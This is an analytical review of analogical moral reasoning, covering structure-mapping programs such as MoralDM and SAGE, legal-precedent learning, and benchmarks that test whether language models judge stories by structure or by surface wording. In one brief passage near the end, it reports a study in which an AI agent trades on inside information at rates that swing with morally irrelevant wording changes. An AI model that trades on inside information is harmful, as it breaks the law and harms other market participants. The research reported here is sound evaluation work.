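In both experiments, Iranians chose the sacrifice significantly more often in the surface version than in the structure version, as structure mapping predicts. The differences among the Americans, who did not know the stories, were not significant. But with only about a dozen Americans per version, the experiments had little chance of detecting differences of the size found among the Iranians.

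The third row does not fit the theory well. If changing the structure blocks the inference, changing the surface as well should not restore it, yet 82% of the Iranians who read that version of the wrestling story chose to lose. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that these participants were thinking of other stories that praise sacrifice, chiefly one about a different wrestler and one about a running race. Some evidence supports this, since 31% of them named another story, compared with 12% in the surface version. However, the researchers offered this explanation after the results were in.

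The line between surface and structure is also debatable. Paying for a wedding counts as a surface change from buying a house, while buying expensive clothes counts as a structural one. In all three cases, a champion can lose a match to please a mother. The clothes differ because nobody needs them, but calling that difference structural assumes that need matters to the verdict. The tank story changes the relations more obviously, but the option of calling in a strike makes the sacrifice less necessary, which gives people a reason to choose the sacrifice less often whether or not they know the original story. The American figure also fell by half, though the group was so small that this may be chance.

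The participants' comments fit the theory better. In the wrestling experiment, 66 of the Iranians who chose to lose mentioned structural similarities to the traditional story, and 32 mentioned surface similarities. Among those who chose to win, 20 mentioned structural differences and 2 mentioned surface differences. Participants gave these answers after choosing, so some may have been justifying a decision they had reached in another way.

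Recall was high by laboratory standards. In the surface version of the wrestling story, 66% of Iranians thought of Pourya Vali, and 51% did when both surface and structure had changed. For the tank story, the figures were 93% and 79%. Dehghani and colleagues attribute the high recall to the stories' importance and frequent retelling. The experiments provide good evidence that familiar stories affect moral choices, but weaker evidence that relational structure determines how they do so.

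### MoralDM and its two routes

*MoralDM* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) describes a program that decides moral dilemmas using both explicit rules and analogies with solved cases. A language system translated eight of the sixteen test dilemmas from simplified English into logic with the experimenters' help, and the experimenters encoded the other eight by hand. In one dilemma, a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp. Sending it to a second camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Most people choose not to redirect the convoy.

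The rule-based route starts by adding up lives, which gives 900 for diverting the convoy and −900 for doing nothing. If no protected value is at stake, the program picks the higher total. If one is, the program treats two totals A and B as close when |A − B| ≤ k × max(|A|, |B|), and it raises k to become less sensitive to numbers. When the totals count as close, it picks the option that doesn't violate the protected value. In *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*, Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008) report that k rises to 1 for the convoy and that the program then chooses to do nothing. The printed formula doesn't give that result, since the totals differ by 1,800 and the right-hand side is only 900.

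The analogical route uses SME to compare the new dilemma with every solved one. A solved case gets a vote if it is similar enough to the new one and the totals are close in both cases or far apart in both. The option with the most votes wins, and average similarity breaks ties. For the convoy, a suitable precedent is a dilemma about moving road-safety money to an area where it would save 200 lives instead of 50. The solution was to leave the money where it was, so the candidate inference is to leave the convoy alone.

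If only one route produces an answer, MoralDM uses it, and if the two disagree, it follows the rules. In a test on four scenarios from Waldmann and Dieterich's experiments, analogy gave the wrong answer once, but the program followed the rules instead and so agreed with most human participants on all four. On twelve dilemmas by Ritov and Baron, the rules alone got 8 right, and analogy alone and the full program each got 11. For example, the program had no rule that Israelis might treat land as a protected value, but it could draw an analogy to cases such as one about a nature preserve.

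The score of 11 out of 12 is less impressive than it looks. Blass and Forbus later set aside all their dilemmas from outside Waldmann and Dieterich's study because the right answer to every one was "do nothing". If those include Ritov and Baron's twelve, a program that always answered "do nothing" would have scored 12. MoralDM also avoided the problem of retrieval by searching its whole memory, though its designers planned to add MAC/FAC later.

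Dehghani and colleagues also tested whether the analogical route improved with experience. They formed 254 libraries of one to seven cases from eight solved scenarios and tested each library on the scenarios it left out. Larger libraries produced more right answers and fewer failures to answer. The share of wrong answers went from 18% to 25%, a change that was not statistically significant. Each stored case voted separately, and the program could not merge similar cases to identify which facts recurred and which appeared in only one.

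## Forming a general pattern from several cases

Gentner and Forbus (2025) note that when people align two cases, the relations they share become more noticeable and may become the starting point for an abstraction. A program can imitate this by merging cases that align well and recording which facts recur. The resulting pattern, called an analogical generalization, keeps facts shared by many cases and drops those found in only a few.

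The Sequential Analogical Generalization Engine, or SAGE, builds such patterns with the help of SME and MAC/FAC. Forbus (2024) describes the three programs as an "analogy stack", because each one uses those below it. SAGE takes in cases one at a time:

1. It uses MAC/FAC to find the stored case or pattern most similar to the new case.
2. If their similarity exceeds a preset threshold, it merges the two. Otherwise it stores the new case on its own, and later cases may merge with it.
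3. Where the merged cases have different things in the same role, such as a bomb and a trolley, it puts an abstract entity in their place.
4. It keeps every fact from every merged case, along with the share of those cases that contain it. When SME later compares the pattern with a new case, it ignores facts whose share falls below a cutoff.

### Four cases and a cutoff

Suppose SAGE receives four solved cases in an encoding invented for this example. In these cases, a rescuer throws a bomb out of a restaurant onto a patio, throws a bomb out of a theatre into an alley, switches a trolley to a side track, or diverts a torpedo from a ferry towards a small boat. Each case has six facts: what the threat is, where it is, that someone moves it, that the move prevents several deaths, that one death is a side effect of the move, and that moving the threat is right. The table shows the share of merged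 cases that contain each fact. It omits the settings from the three later cases, which all end at 0.25.

| Fact | After case 1 | After case 2 | After case 3 | After case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The threat is a bomb | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| The place is a restaurant | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| The threat is a trolley | – | – | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| The threat is a torpedo | – | – | – | 0.25 |
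| Someone moves the threat | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The move prevents several deaths | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One death is a side effect of the move | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Moving the threat is right | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a cutoff of 0.6, the restaurant drops out of the pattern at the second case and "bomb" at the fourth. The pattern still contains the side effect and a threat, but the threat is now described only by what it does and what happens to it.

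The threshold matters as much as the cutoff. SAGE uses SME's similarity score, but a simpler measure shows the effect: the fraction of a new case's six facts that have a partner. The theatre bomb matches on five facts (0.83), while the trolley and the torpedo each match on four (0.67). All four cases merge at a threshold of 0.5, but 0.75 keeps the trolley and the torpedo out, so the pattern covers only the two bombs and "the threat is a bomb" stays at 1.00. If the threshold is too low, cases with little in common merge, and even relations that matter can fall below the cutoff.

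SAGE measures how often a fact recurs, not whether it matters, so merging cases removes a surface feature only if the cases differ in it. If all four threats had been bombs, "bomb" would have ended with the same share as "side effect".

### Eight confusable dilemmas

Blass and Forbus added SAGE and MAC/FAC to MoralDM to test whether merged patterns make better precedents than separate cases. They used eight dilemmas from Waldmann and Dieterich's study, in four pairs like the patio and the thrown guest. Double effect permits the proposed action in one member of each pair and forbids it in the other. Each dilemma therefore has three "matches", which get the same verdict under the principle, and four "confounds", which get the opposite verdict and include the very similar dilemma it is paired with. A language system again produced the encodings, and the researchers made small corrections by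 hand, such as adding that the passengers die when a trolley hits a bus.

They tested each dilemma with every possible training set drawn from the other seven. There are 127 such sets, not counting the empty one, which makes 1,016 trials for each of four methods:

- **Generalizations only:** MAC/FAC searches the patterns that SAGE has built.
- **Cases only:** MAC/FAC searches the separate cases.
- **Both:** MAC/FAC searches the patterns and the separate cases together.
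- **Exhaustive comparison:** SME compares the new dilemma with every stored case, as in the original MoralDM.

All four methods used a consistency check. If a match suggested something that contradicted the facts already given about the new dilemma, the program rejected the match and tried the next one. MAC/FAC returns at most three matches at a time, and if the program rejected them all, it could search once more without the rejected cases.

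With up to four stored cases, the three methods that used MAC/FAC did about equally well. With five to seven, the one using only generalizations did significantly better than those using only cases or both, and gave the same results as exhaustive comparison. With all seven other cases available, there were only eight trials, and the method using only cases solved six of the eight dilemmas (75%) while every other method solved all eight. Across all library sizes, the effect of method was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055), but it changed significantly with library size.

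The cases-only method had scored nearly 100% with four stored cases, so it got worse as it learned more. In their supplement, Blass and Forbus explain that two searches are usually enough to cover a library of four cases. In a library of seven, both searches can return confounds instead of a match. The methods that used generalizations needed a second search in 25% of trials, compared with 35% for the cases-only method.

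Blass and Forbus think generalizations did better because merging cases removed details such as the bomb, leaving fewer surface features to mislead MAC/FAC. This fits how SAGE works, but merging also shortens the library. If seven cases become three or four entries, two searches can cover them all even if every surface feature survives. The accuracy scores are compatible with both explanations.

### What the check and the hand-written rules contributed

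The consistency check also meant that the program could only give the right answer or none, as Blass and Forbus acknowledge. Its accuracy therefore measures how often it reached an acceptable match before it ran out of things to try. According to their supplement, no method could answer when the library held no match, and every method was nearly always right when it held at least one, so we can estimate the scores from the make-up of the libraries alone. The chance that n cases drawn from three matches and four confounds include at least one match is 1 − C(4, n)/C(7, n), where C(a, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from a.

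| Stored cases | Chance of at least one match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 43% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 3 | 89% |
| 4 | 97% |
| 5 to 7 | 100% |

A program that tried the stored cases in random order and rejected those that failed the check would score about as well, provided it tried them all. The perfect scores are therefore weak evidence that analogy finds the right precedent. The program with generalizations needed fewer second searches, which is better evidence because it means the program reached an acceptable match sooner.

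The check could work only because the program applied hand-written rules to each new dilemma before making any comparison. Some rules determined whether each choice violated a protected value, how many people it affected, and whether it was an action or an omission. Others determined whether the action prevented a bad outcome and whether the harm was the means of preventing it or a side effect.

The training cases were the same dilemmas with the right choice and a justification for it added. The justification listed the conditions that the rules computed. Suppose the program compares a new dilemma, the thrown guest, with the patio case. The patio justification suggests that the harm in the new dilemma is not a means to an end, but the rules have already established that it is, so the check can reject the match. The program can do this without knowing the right answer, but it needs the one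 relation that separates the right answer from the wrong one, and people wrote the rule that detects that relation.

A much simpler learner that considered only whether the harm was a means could solve all eight dilemmas after seeing one example of each kind, without aligning or merging anything. The two bomb justifications differ in only one statement, about whether the harm is a means, and that statement distinguishes the categories. This weakens Blass and Forbus's argument that their justifications were too alike to give the program ready-made categories.

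They also point out that the program followed double effect without having it as an explicit rule. This is true in a limited sense, because the program learned from its solved cases which verdict goes with a harmful means and which with a harmful side effect. But it didn't have to discover that the distinction matters, since every justification mentioned it, or work out from a story's events which kind of harm had occurred. The experiment supports using generalizations to find precedents once someone has described the cases in the right terms, but it hardly tests whether a learner can find those terms for itself.

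Blass and Forbus call their results preliminary. They attribute the good performance on so few cases to the simple encodings, the predefined rules for protected values and the restriction to double effect. They suggest that a program might eventually use analogical generalization to learn the facts their rules computed as well. They also hoped to move on to cultural stories such as Aesop's fables.

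### When nobody supplies the relations

McLure, Friedman and Forbus (2015), in *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses*, tested SAGE on drawings and maps that a sketching program encoded automatically. They used 44 sketches of things such as arches, bridges and triangles, some of them deliberately false examples, and 60 regions circled on a strategy-game map, such as straits and peninsulas. No consistency check guaranteed the answers. On the sketches, generalizations and separate stored examples both scored 55%. On the map, generalizations scored 62% at their best threshold and separate examples scored 53%, but the difference was not significant. McLure and colleagues suggest that the sketch categories were too small. With only four bridges, at least three had to be alike for two to merge and another to match the result.

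Blass (2018) used law as a harder test in *Legal, Ethical, Customizable Artificial Intelligence*. Courts in common-law countries decide new disputes partly by following earlier decisions, so a later decision can be used to independently check what a program has learned from its precedents. The same group's work on norms took a different direction. For example, Olson's *A Formal Theory of Norms* relies on mathematical theories of evidence and on defeasible reasoning, in which exceptions can override default conclusions.

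The legal cases came from real Illinois disputes over trespass, assault and battery. Researchers simplified the English, and a language system translated it into logic without hand-written legal concepts. The translations recorded events and the people and things involved, but the system could not express how the facts led to the court's conclusion. Blass (2023) notes in *Extracting and Applying Legal Rules from Precedent Cases* that analogical reasoning generally depends on this kind of deeper structure.

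Without conclusion verification, SAGE did badly on trespass. Blass and Forbus, in *Conclusion-Verified Analogical Schema Induction*, report that only 3 of 29 trespass cases merged at a threshold of 0.1, which is already very low. At 0.01, more merged, but often for the wrong reasons, and no threshold in between worked well.

Two of the cases show what went wrong. In one, a man rode his motorcycle into a bank's car park at night, hit a chain across the exit and died. In the other, a landowner gave his daughter a piece of land, a neighbour destroyed the fence on it, and the father later died. SME should have paired the motorcyclist with the neighbour, because both were trespassers. It was misled because both plaintiffs, the motorcyclist and the daughter, owned something and both stories contained a death. Even when SME was required to align the two trespasses, it misaligned the facts that explained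 them.

Blass and Forbus listed in advance the facts that a good pattern for each kind of case should contain. For trespass, these included that the victim owned the property and that the trespasser, or something belonging to the trespasser, was on it. None of SAGE's five trespass patterns contained all the listed facts. Some kept irrelevant coincidences, such as that the people involved were walking dogs or driving at the time.

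The five trespass patterns covered 15 cases, an average of three each. A coincidence found in two of three cases has a share of 0.67, which is above the cutoff of 0.6, so it stays in the pattern. The method needs more cases per pattern to remove such coincidences, but cases this different rarely merge for good reasons.

SAGE did better on assault, where two of its three patterns contained every necessary fact. The encodings of the assault cases consistently had specific relations for the person making a threat and the person threatened, while the trespass encodings used general relations that appeared in many unrelated events. Nobody had added the threat relations to help SAGE learn assault law, but they made the central facts of assault easy to align.

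Blass and Forbus then changed the test for merging. Their modified program hides the new case's conclusion and checks whether a stored case would allow SME to infer it. If so, it merges the two cases, however low their similarity score. With this change, four of nine trespass patterns contained all the necessary facts. Because SAGE's results depend on the order in which it receives cases, the researchers had put similar cases next to each other to help both versions.

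Blass and Forbus tested the modified program on 100 cases in *Analogical Reasoning, Generalization, and Rule Learning for Common Law Reasoning* (2023), holding out each case in turn. The program had to state who had or had not wronged whom, and by which act, so there is no simple chance score. Using direct analogy, it got 17 cases right on its first answer. When it could compare its answer with the court's decision and try again, up to six times, it solved 46. This comparison gave the program more help than the consistency check in the 2015 experiment did, but the improvement suggests that a program's accuracy can depend heavily on having a way to reject its mistakes.

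The program solved 17 cases at the first attempt, 11 of them by analogy with cases that had never merged with any other. When Blass and Forbus converted the patterns into if-then rules, the program got 47 cases right. However, in 24 of those the court had found nobody liable, and the program counted as right if none of its rules led to the conclusion that someone was. It would have scored 29 with no rules at all. Among the 71 cases in which someone was liable, the program solved 23 with rules and 14 by direct analogy at the first attempt.

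Blass and Forbus had expected irrelevant facts to disappear as cases merged, because legal cases vary so widely that few facts besides the legally relevant ones should recur. They now accept that this expectation may be wrong and that some other process may have to remove irrelevant facts from the patterns, though they do not think their results settle the question.

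## How far language models judge stories by structure

Blass and Forbus could read their program's patterns and see which irrelevant facts remained in them. A language model takes in a story as plain text, and what it has learned is spread over billions of internal weights, so researchers have no such list of patterns to read. Instead, they mostly change the story and check whether the model's verdict changes.

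Researchers can use two tests to check how far a language model judges stories by structure. In an invariance test, they change a story's surface features but keep its relational structure, so the model's verdict should stay the same. For example, the boy who cried wolf becomes an engineer who invents faults. In a contrast test, they change one relevant fact and keep everything else, so the verdict should flip. For example, the boy now shouts because he has seen a wolf. This version and the original form a contrast pair, which is two cases that differ in one small respect.

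Without grasping the norm, a model can pass every invariance test by condemning everybody, or every contrast test by reversing its verdict whenever a word changes. Passing both kinds of test this way is harder, but only if the cases are well made. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examines whether the parts of a model that seem to handle morality respond to moral content or to cue words. In one of its pairs, the model has to complete a sentence about lying to save innocent lives and another about lying to save one's public face. The lies differ in purpose, which is morally relevant, but only one sentence contains the word "innocent", so a model could get the pair right by reacting to that word.

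### Moral Stories

*Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to control for such cues. It contains 12,000 short stories that paid contributors wrote around everyday norms. Each story has seven sentences: a norm, a situation, what a character wants, an action that achieves it within the norm, another that achieves it by breaking the norm, and a consequence of each action. In one story, the norm is to keep pets on a leash, and James wants to tire out his border collie. He either walks her on the leash for an hour or lets her off to run around, in which case she jumps on a pedestrian.

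Emelin and colleagues trained a language model called RoBERTa to label the actions as moral or immoral. They divided the stories into training and test sets in three ways:

- **Norm distance:** the test stories had the norms least like those in training.
- **Lexical bias:** the researchers found 100 words that were typical of moral or of immoral actions, and chose test actions that contained none of them.
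- **Minimal pairs:** the test stories were those whose two actions had the most similar wording.

| What the classifier read | Norm distance | Lexical bias | Minimal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 84% | 79% | 80% |
| Action and norm | 92% | 88% | 87% |
| Action, norm, situation and intention | 93% | 92% | 90% |
| All of these and the consequence | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The classifier did worse without the telltale words when it was given only the action. The difference almost disappeared when it was also given the norm and the context, so it seems to have relied on individual words mainly when it had little other information.

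The high scores in the last row are weak evidence of moral judgment because the consequences alone were enough for 98% to 99%. The writers tended to give good deeds happy endings and bad deeds unhappy ones, so the classifier could rely on the mood of the ending, and none of the three splits removed that shortcut. The actions in the minimal pairs also still differed considerably. On a measure of how much text must be edited to turn one action into the other, they averaged 0.46, compared with 0.85 in training.

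Ben Fitzgerald tried much smaller edits in 2024, in a four-week project for BlueDot's AI alignment course. He built a contrast set from Moral Stories by changing a few words in a description so that the correct label changed too. Classifiers trained on Moral Stories were 99.8% accurate before the edits, but changing as few as three to five words cut their accuracy to as low as 51%. When he instead added wording that hinted at a particular label, accuracy fell to 77%. Attaching a misleading norm to the situation lowered it only to 98.8%.

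The meaning of the 51% score depends on the test set. If every case was edited, a classifier that missed every edit would score close to zero, because its old verdicts would now be wrong, so 51% would mean that it detected about half of the edits. If the set was an even mixture of edited and original cases, the same score would mean that it detected almost none. Either way, it missed facts that decided the verdict. It is also odd that misleading norms made little difference, because the norm had helped Emelin and colleagues' classifier a good deal. One possible explanation is that a classifier scoring 99.8% was already using something easier, such as the mood of the endings.

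### Matching stories by their proverbs

Unlike labelling an action, the task in *ARN* (Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023) requires a model to compare stories. The model reads one story and chooses which of two others is analogous to it. Stories count as analogous if they illustrate the same proverb, such as "no pain, no gain". The wrong choice, or distractor, illustrates a different proverb.

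The researchers also controlled how much the stories looked alike. They called a story "near" if it shared many characters, relationships, actions, goals and locations with the first story, and "far" if it shared few or none. In the hardest condition, the analogous story is far and the distractor is near. For example, the first story might be about trouble at work that ends in a reward. The distractor would be about trouble at work that ends in rejection, and the analogous story would be about a breakup followed by better times.

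The benchmark has 1,096 such sets of three stories. Guessing would score 50%.

| Right answer | Distractor | GPT-4 | UnifiedQA-11B | Text similarity only | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Far | 94.0% | 60.7% | 84.3% | 98.6% |
| Near | Near | 92.5% | 61.2% | 71.5% | 97.2% |
| Far | Far | 57.1% | 54.8% | 12.6% | 96.8% |
| Far | Near | 29.1% | 74.6% | 1.0% | 91.4% |

GPT-4 scored close to the two human participants when the right answer looked like the first story. In the last row it did much worse than guessing, so it usually chose the lookalike. Similar actions lowered its accuracy more than similar characters or places did.

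The 1% in the text-similarity column partly reflects how the stories were chosen. The program in that column picks whichever story has the more similar overall wording and topic, and the researchers used the same program to select many of the stories. UnifiedQA, a much smaller model trained to answer questions, beat GPT-4 in the hardest condition but did poorly in the easy ones. Sourati and colleagues credit its training on questions of this form. They also note that a model could do well in the hardest condition just by picking the less similar story, though they think it unlikely that any model had learned to do this.

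Showing the models solved examples didn't help much. GPT-4 improved slightly on far analogies. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 gained nearly ten points on far analogies but lost much of their accuracy on near analogies, which looks more like a change of bias than better reasoning.

### Letting a model supply the abstractions

The structure-mapping programs had the opposite problem. They could align a bomb with a trolley only after a person had described both with the same relation, "moves". *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-Derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write these descriptions instead.

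Their system, YARN, has the model split each story into events and then redescribe the events in more general terms. "Johnny had too many projects" becomes a "tasks workload", a "struggle" and the "main event" of its story. Much like SME, a separate program then pairs the events of two stories one to one, but it scores the descriptions by text similarity and does not require identical relations. Johnny's workload can therefore correspond to the loss of a relationship in another story, since both are struggles and main events.

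On ARN's far analogies, YARN with the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B scored 24% when it compared the raw events and 47%, about the level of guessing, with the best of its main abstraction settings. The same model scored 52% when asked to match the events itself, or 42% if it reasoned step by step first. On near analogies, YARN's best main setting reached 69%, while the model reasoning step by step reached 79%.

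YARN beat chance in all four ARN conditions when the model reduced each story to a single phrase. But a single phrase leaves no events to align, so this success came more from summarising than from structure mapping.

Some errors seem to occur because the model's description stayed too close to the story. For example, it described "Their second anniversary is tomorrow" as "relationship-anniversary", which misses that the couple have come through hard times. The similarity measure could also score "reward for hard work" and "rejection after hard work" as alike because they contain related words. A system that learns norms needs to avoid that mistake, since the verdict is often about how a person was treated.

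Khojasteh and colleagues also object to ARN's definition of analogy. Two stories can illustrate the same proverb with opposite events, as when one parent has faithful children and another has unfaithful ones. No one-to-one alignment will match such stories, so some of YARN's failures are on a task other than alignment. This doesn't explain GPT-4's failures in the same way, because people solved nearly all of the sampled items and GPT-4 was free to use any method they used.

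Accuracy also depends heavily on the question asked. On near analogies presented sentence by sentence, Qwen chose correctly 88% of the time when asked about the stories' high-level message and 52% when asked to match their events. It may have chosen the right story by recognizing a familiar moral, without working out which events corresponded. All of YARN's results come from two models of about 8 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the largest current models.

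### Stating the norm behind a story

A model that has grasped a norm should be able to state it, whether the story shows somebody keeping the norm or breaking it. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do this for cultural norms. They had another language model turn each norm into scenarios of up to three kinds, in which somebody is about to act, has followed the norm or has broken it. The behaviour varies while the norm stays the same, so the model being trained can't succeed just by describing what people did. The final training set had 1,290 examples covering 610 norms, of which 340 had all three kinds of scenario and the rest had only violations.

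The trained model then writes the norms that apply to a user's question, and a second model, with no extra training, uses them to answer. On questions from SafeWorld, a test of cultural knowledge, the share of answers reflecting a relevant norm rose from 52.4% to 76.8%.

Most of that gain did not depend on the training. An untrained version of the norm-writing model reached 72.7%, or 74.1% when given three worked examples. When two people checked a sample of 50 questions without knowing which system produced each answer, the untrained model with three examples scored slightly higher than the trained one, though the difference was well within the margin of error.

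Zhang and colleagues also tested the norm-writing model on 1,000 of the Moral Stories, asking it to state the norm from the actions and their context. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge model scored the untrained version at 0.798, the trained version at 0.831 and the version with three examples at 0.852. The model could evidently name everyday norms before training. It may have grasped what the stories have in common, but Moral Stories has been public since 2020 and its norms are commonplace, so the model may well have read many of them before.

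### Rewording the story

Most current tests of moral verdicts are invariance tests. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) ran the largest of those considered here, in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They had four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) judge who was at fault in 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Another model edited the posts, and two reviewers who checked 100 of the edited versions agreed that all of them preserved the central conflict.

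| Change | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Removing a sentence, or changing or adding a trivial detail | 7.5% |
| Adding a cue such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| Retelling the quarrel without the forum's style, in the first or third person | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the same instructions to the system message | 22.5% |
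| Giving no instructions and inferring the verdict from the advice | 55.0% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva regard the 7.5% of verdicts that changed after trivial edits as noise, because the models disagreed with themselves on 8.3% of the unedited posts. The two figures aren't quite comparable. A post counted towards the 8.3% if any of three runs differed, which is more likely to happen by chance than a single edited run differing from the usual verdict. If the runs vary independently, chance alone would change about 3% to 5.5% of verdicts, a third to two thirds of the 8.3%. Trivial edits therefore probably have a small effect.

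The retellings had a much larger effect, but it is less clearly a mistake, because who tells a story can be evidence about what happened. Someone describing his own quarrel has a reason to leave things out, and a neutral third-person account removes that reason for doubt. Some of the flips may also come from the instructions, which the researchers tailored to each format.

Changing the instructions adds no evidence about the quarrel that could justify a different verdict. Yet the models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases when they had to choose a label and in 9.2% when they simply replied to the post. The second figure is less certain, because another model sorted the free replies into categories and human annotators agreed on only 66% of a sample. Models built to reason at length before answering were not much more consistent, and changed 19.4% of their verdicts.

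Verdicts flipped mostly in ambiguous quarrels. In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's choice to drink tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models at first blamed nobody. Replacing his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" made three of them blame him. By contrast, verdicts that blamed only the other party flipped 8.9% of the time.

Instability is more worrying in an agent that can act. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) uses a published scenario in which an AI agent can trade on inside information. Changes to the wording and other morally irrelevant details shifted DeepSeek V3.1's violation rate by up to 70.7 percentage points, with 300 runs of each version. Some other models refused to trade in every version. They may either firmly understand why insider trading is wrong or have learned to recognise that particular scenario.

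Models were steadier in other tests. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), eight models listed the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases. Irrelevant changes often altered how many features a model listed, but not the substance of the list. The paper also argues that such tests are better at detecting failure than at confirming success.

In a dilemma from *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), rain starts to fall on an unframed watercolour and on a healthy spaniel in its waterproof coat, and the model has to choose which to help first. Only the painting is in danger. A model that chose the dog in every paraphrase would look stable, but it could still be following the surface rule "save the living thing".

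### Changing the facts

Few of these studies also test whether models change their judgments when the meaning of a case changes. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) does, using clinical dilemmas and three leading models. Paraphrases flipped fewer than 9% of decisions on average, however heavy the rewording. Simply repeating the question flipped 3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The flip rate rose sharply when the researchers reversed the ethical meaning of the case.

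We would expect this pattern from a model that follows the content. But reversing the whole ethical meaning of a case is a large change, and a model could notice it while missing finer distinctions. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) used smaller edits. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models rated the two about equally. The models also objected to traps for both rats and cats. These were older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and newer ones may do better. But the same models had closely matched human ratings on the original 30 scenarios, which suggests that agreement on familiar cases can prove little.

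For some edits, it is unclear whether the verdict should change. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) keeps the physical consequences fixed and varies the victim's distress, or how close the victim is to the person deciding. People disagree about whether it is morally permissible to break a rule for a friend but not for a stranger, so test designers have to take a side before calling the friendship a surface feature.

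### Learned relations or familiar text

These findings have two possible explanations. Large models may have learned relations, so rewording rarely disturbs their judgments. Or they may have been trained on so many similar stories that almost any ordinary rewording still resembles one of them. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026), which looks for analogical reasoning inside models, treats the question of abstraction or sophisticated pattern matching as unresolved.

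The stability results fit both readings. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose posts from early 2025 to reduce the chance that the models had seen them, but similar quarrels about tea and girlfriends had appeared before, on that forum and elsewhere. The failures on far analogies favour the second reading, but they come from GPT-4 and from small models. It is reasonable to conclude that trivial edits seldom mislead recent models about ordinary cases. These studies have not yet shown that the models follow the structure when a strong surface resemblance suggests a different judgement.

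The two readings are also partly compatible, because reading a great deal of similar text may be how a model comes to represent relations. SAGE could leave the bomb out of its pattern only because its cases included a trolley and a torpedo, and a model trained on false alarms in thousands of settings has had far more variety. The two readings predict different results only out of distribution, when a familiar structure appears in a truly unfamiliar setting.

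In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested how training a model on one value affects how it handles others. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, the company's written statement of how its models should behave. They fine-tuned four openly available models on 49 of these values, one at a time, and measured how each model's choices changed on all 66. Each score was the share of the remaining gap to 100% that the training closed. For example, if a model followed a value in 60% of test conflicts before training and 70% after, the score was 0.25.

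The researchers then tried to predict those scores without doing the training. One method measured the text similarity between the values' written descriptions. Another used activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. For each value, they averaged the difference between a model's activations on responses that supported the value and on responses that opposed it, then checked how closely the average differences for two values matched.

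The descriptions were almost useless, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best methods based on activations reached 0.45. Such methods could have reached at most 0.89, because training on one value can affect a second more than the reverse, but a similarity score is the same in both directions.

Similar wording in the descriptions of two values evidently isn't why training on one spreads to the other, which counts against the crudest version of the familiar-text reading. The activations predicted this spread much better than the descriptions did, but they also had the advantage of coming from examples of the values in use. When Liu and colleagues applied ordinary text similarity to those example responses, it too predicted the spread much better than the descriptions did, though not as well as the activations. The models also arranged the values in very similar ways, with an average correlation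 of 0.84, which could be because they learned the same relations or because they were trained on much the same text.

Activations can also encode surface features such as tone. Responses that show patience and responses that show empathy may both be warm, so a model trained on one might pick up the warmth and appear to have learned some of the other. To tell whether a model has learned the value or the tone, researchers would need responses that express different values in the same tone.

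## Choosing cases that separate the norm from its look-alikes

Responses that express different values in the same tone would be useful for training as well as testing. So would the edited stories from contrast and invariance tests, because a few cases that separate the norm from its look-alikes can be more useful than any number of ordinary ones.

### Near misses

In 1970, Patrick Winston described a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from scenes made of toy blocks. It relied on near misses, which are negative examples that closely resemble a positive one, ideally differing in only one respect. If an arch and a failed arch differ in one fact, the program can make that fact a requirement. McLure and colleagues point out that the teacher had to choose and label the near misses and know how the program represented the scenes.

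McLure and colleagues' own program, ALIGN, finds near misses by itself. It adds four steps to the merging of similar cases in SAGE:

1. For each labelled example, ALIGN uses MAC/FAC to retrieve similar examples with a different label. A pair counts as a near miss if its similarity exceeds a threshold.
2. SME aligns the two examples. ALIGN turns each fact that only the positive example has into a proposed requirement, and each fact that only the negative example has into a proposed bar.
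3. When SAGE merges the positive example with others of its kind, ALIGN drops any requirement that one of them fails and any bar that one of them would trigger.
4. To label a new example, ALIGN retrieves similar ones and rejects any label whose remaining conditions the new example does not meet. If it has rejected every label after three retrievals, it picks the one with the most support.

Suppose that, in an encoding invented for this example, the patio-bomb case and the thrown-guest case align well enough to form a near miss. The patio case has four facts that the thrown-guest case lacks, and each becomes a proposed requirement for acting. ALIGN then merges the patio case with the trolley switch, and later with the looped track, where the victim's body stops the trolley.

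| Proposed requirement | After the switch | After the loop, if acting is right |
|---|---|---|
| The rescuer moves a bomb | Dropped | – |
| It lands on a patio | Dropped | – |
| The rescuer moves the threat, not a victim | Kept | Kept |
| The death is a side effect | Kept | Dropped |

The near miss narrows the search to four facts, and the switch case eliminates the two that are surface features. The teacher's verdict on the loop case then settles which of the two remaining accounts is right, and so which norm the program learns. If the teacher follows double effect and labels acting on the loop as wrong, the program keeps the requirement that the harm be a side effect.

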